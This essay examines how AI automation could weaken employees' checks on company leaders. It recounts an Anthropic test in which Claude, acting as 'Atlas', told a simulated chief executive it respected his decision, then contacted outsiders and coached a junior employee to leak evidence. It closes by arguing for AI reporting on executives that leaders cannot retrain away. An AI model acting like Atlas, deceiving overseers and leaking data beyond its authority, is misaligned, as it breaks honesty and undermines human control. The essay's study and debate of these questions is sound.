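In 2023, OpenAI couldn't have replaced the staff who threatened to leave. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and needs 600 of them to develop its next model. If 401 leave, the work stops. If automation reduces the number it needs to 50, 951 would have to leave to stop it. The chief executive would only have to persuade 50 people to stay, and could offer them enough money to do so.

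The threat may not weaken steadily, however. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. For a while, the people who do those tasks could have more bargaining power than researchers have now, and a dozen of them might be able to stop a project by leaving. But a dozen senior people are likely to know the chief executive well and own a lot of stock.

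Companies can also reduce their dependence on staff by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce.

If AI could keep a company running without its staff, a mass threat to quit, like the letter that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, would worry directors less. Automation could therefore help an independent board remove a popular leader. It would do the most harm at companies such as Meta and SpaceX, where the staff's ability to quit is one of the few checks left on the leader.

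### Votes that outlast the jobs

A vote fixed in a charter doesn't depend on how useful the voter is. Anthropic's Class E shares, for example, would carry the same votes even if Claude did nearly all of their holders' work.

But the number of voters could fall, and the leadership would choose who remained. If a company shrank from 1,000 employees to 100, a rule that lets 10% of staff demand a review would need only ten signatures, so a small faction could use it, while a rule that requires 100 signatures would need every employee to sign. The charter could let laid-off employees keep their vote for two years. It could also transfer the staff's power to trustees once the workforce fell below a set size.

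The remaining voters may also know less. Today, the people who ran a safety test can contradict a chief executive who lies about it. If agents run the test and write the summary, perhaps two or three people will have read the original results. Monitoring training runs is already one of the tasks OpenAI's agents do best, and a person doing it might notice that something has gone wrong. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents now solve many of those problems. This helps productivity, but engineers may hear less about what is happening on other teams.

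Outside authorities would have fewer witnesses to interview but possibly better records. An improper order spoken to a colleague may leave no record, while an instruction to an AI agent can leave an exact copy. Investigators could rely on these records only if the company kept them and the chief executive had no access to a model that didn't record his requests.

Directors and trustees would also keep their legal powers, but they need someone to carry out their decisions. When a board dismisses a chief executive now, employees close his accounts and take instructions from his successor. AI systems loyal to him personally might keep following his orders, and the board would have to go to court or find someone able to shut them down. A company could reduce this danger by making sure that its systems take orders from whoever holds the office, and that a board committee can change whose orders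 they follow without the chief executive's help.

### Claude and a simulated chief executive

AI systems might sometimes take over the whistleblower's role too. In July 2026, Anthropic published research in which Claude kept acting on a safety concern after the head of a simulated company rejected it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that this leader was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose name appeared only in the transcripts.

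The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and made it an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. It could read staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The researchers then led it to conflicting results from a safety test of a model the company was about to release.

Atlas raised the problem with the team and then emailed the simulated Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas answered that it respected his decision. It then tried to contact outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and encouraged and helped her to leak it.

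None of this happened at the real company, and the test is weak evidence of how often Claude would do the same in an ordinary workplace. The researchers designed the scenario to look like a cover-up, and the instruction to do the right thing may have encouraged Atlas to continue. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous and itself as the company best placed to handle the danger. The test does show that a model can say it accepts a leader's decision and then work against it.

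### Whether AI systems should report on leaders

The main argument for letting AI systems report misconduct is that they may be the only witnesses. If agents do most of the work, a chief executive who wants a test result changed will have to ask an agent. Unlike an employee, the agent has no shares or career to lose by reporting him. A leader who knew that any of several thousand agents might report him would probably be more careful about what he asked for.

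Forethought favours a narrow form of reporting by AI systems, in which they alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. A company could extend this to a short list of other acts, such as falsifying a safety test.

Aengus Lynch, who led the Atlas research, worries about AI systems that override people, even for good reasons. He told the Bureau that an AI might later act on selfish motives. He also asked who was accountable for the leak, since nobody had told Claude to leak anything or to coach Jenny. She had made a choice, but had based it largely on what Atlas told her.

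False alarms are another problem. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At that volume, if its agents wrongly reported a leader once in every ten million decisions, they would send about 100 false reports a month, and directors might stop reading them. Someone who wanted the chief executive's job could also cause a false report by planting a forged document where an agent would find it.

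An assistant that reads everybody's messages could also help the leadership. It might tell the chief executive about a petition weeks before employees were ready to submit it. A company that let AI report on its leaders would also need a rule against using AI to watch staff who organise a review.

Anthropic called Atlas's behaviour "clear misaligned behaviour" that researchers should study and reduce. It has good reason to want less of this behaviour, because a business can't safely give its files to an assistant that might leak them. But if Anthropic trained its models never to go against an executive, it would also remove a possible check on its own leaders.

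A compromise would be to let the model send a report to one fixed recipient, such as a committee of independent directors or trustees, and do nothing else. Atlas wrote to its team, the chief executive, outside researchers and Jenny but, in the Bureau's account, never to the directors. People would judge the evidence, and a mistaken report would take up some of their time without making anything public. The chief executive shouldn't be able to block these reports or retrain the model to stop sending them, so any change to the reporting rule would need the recipients' consent.
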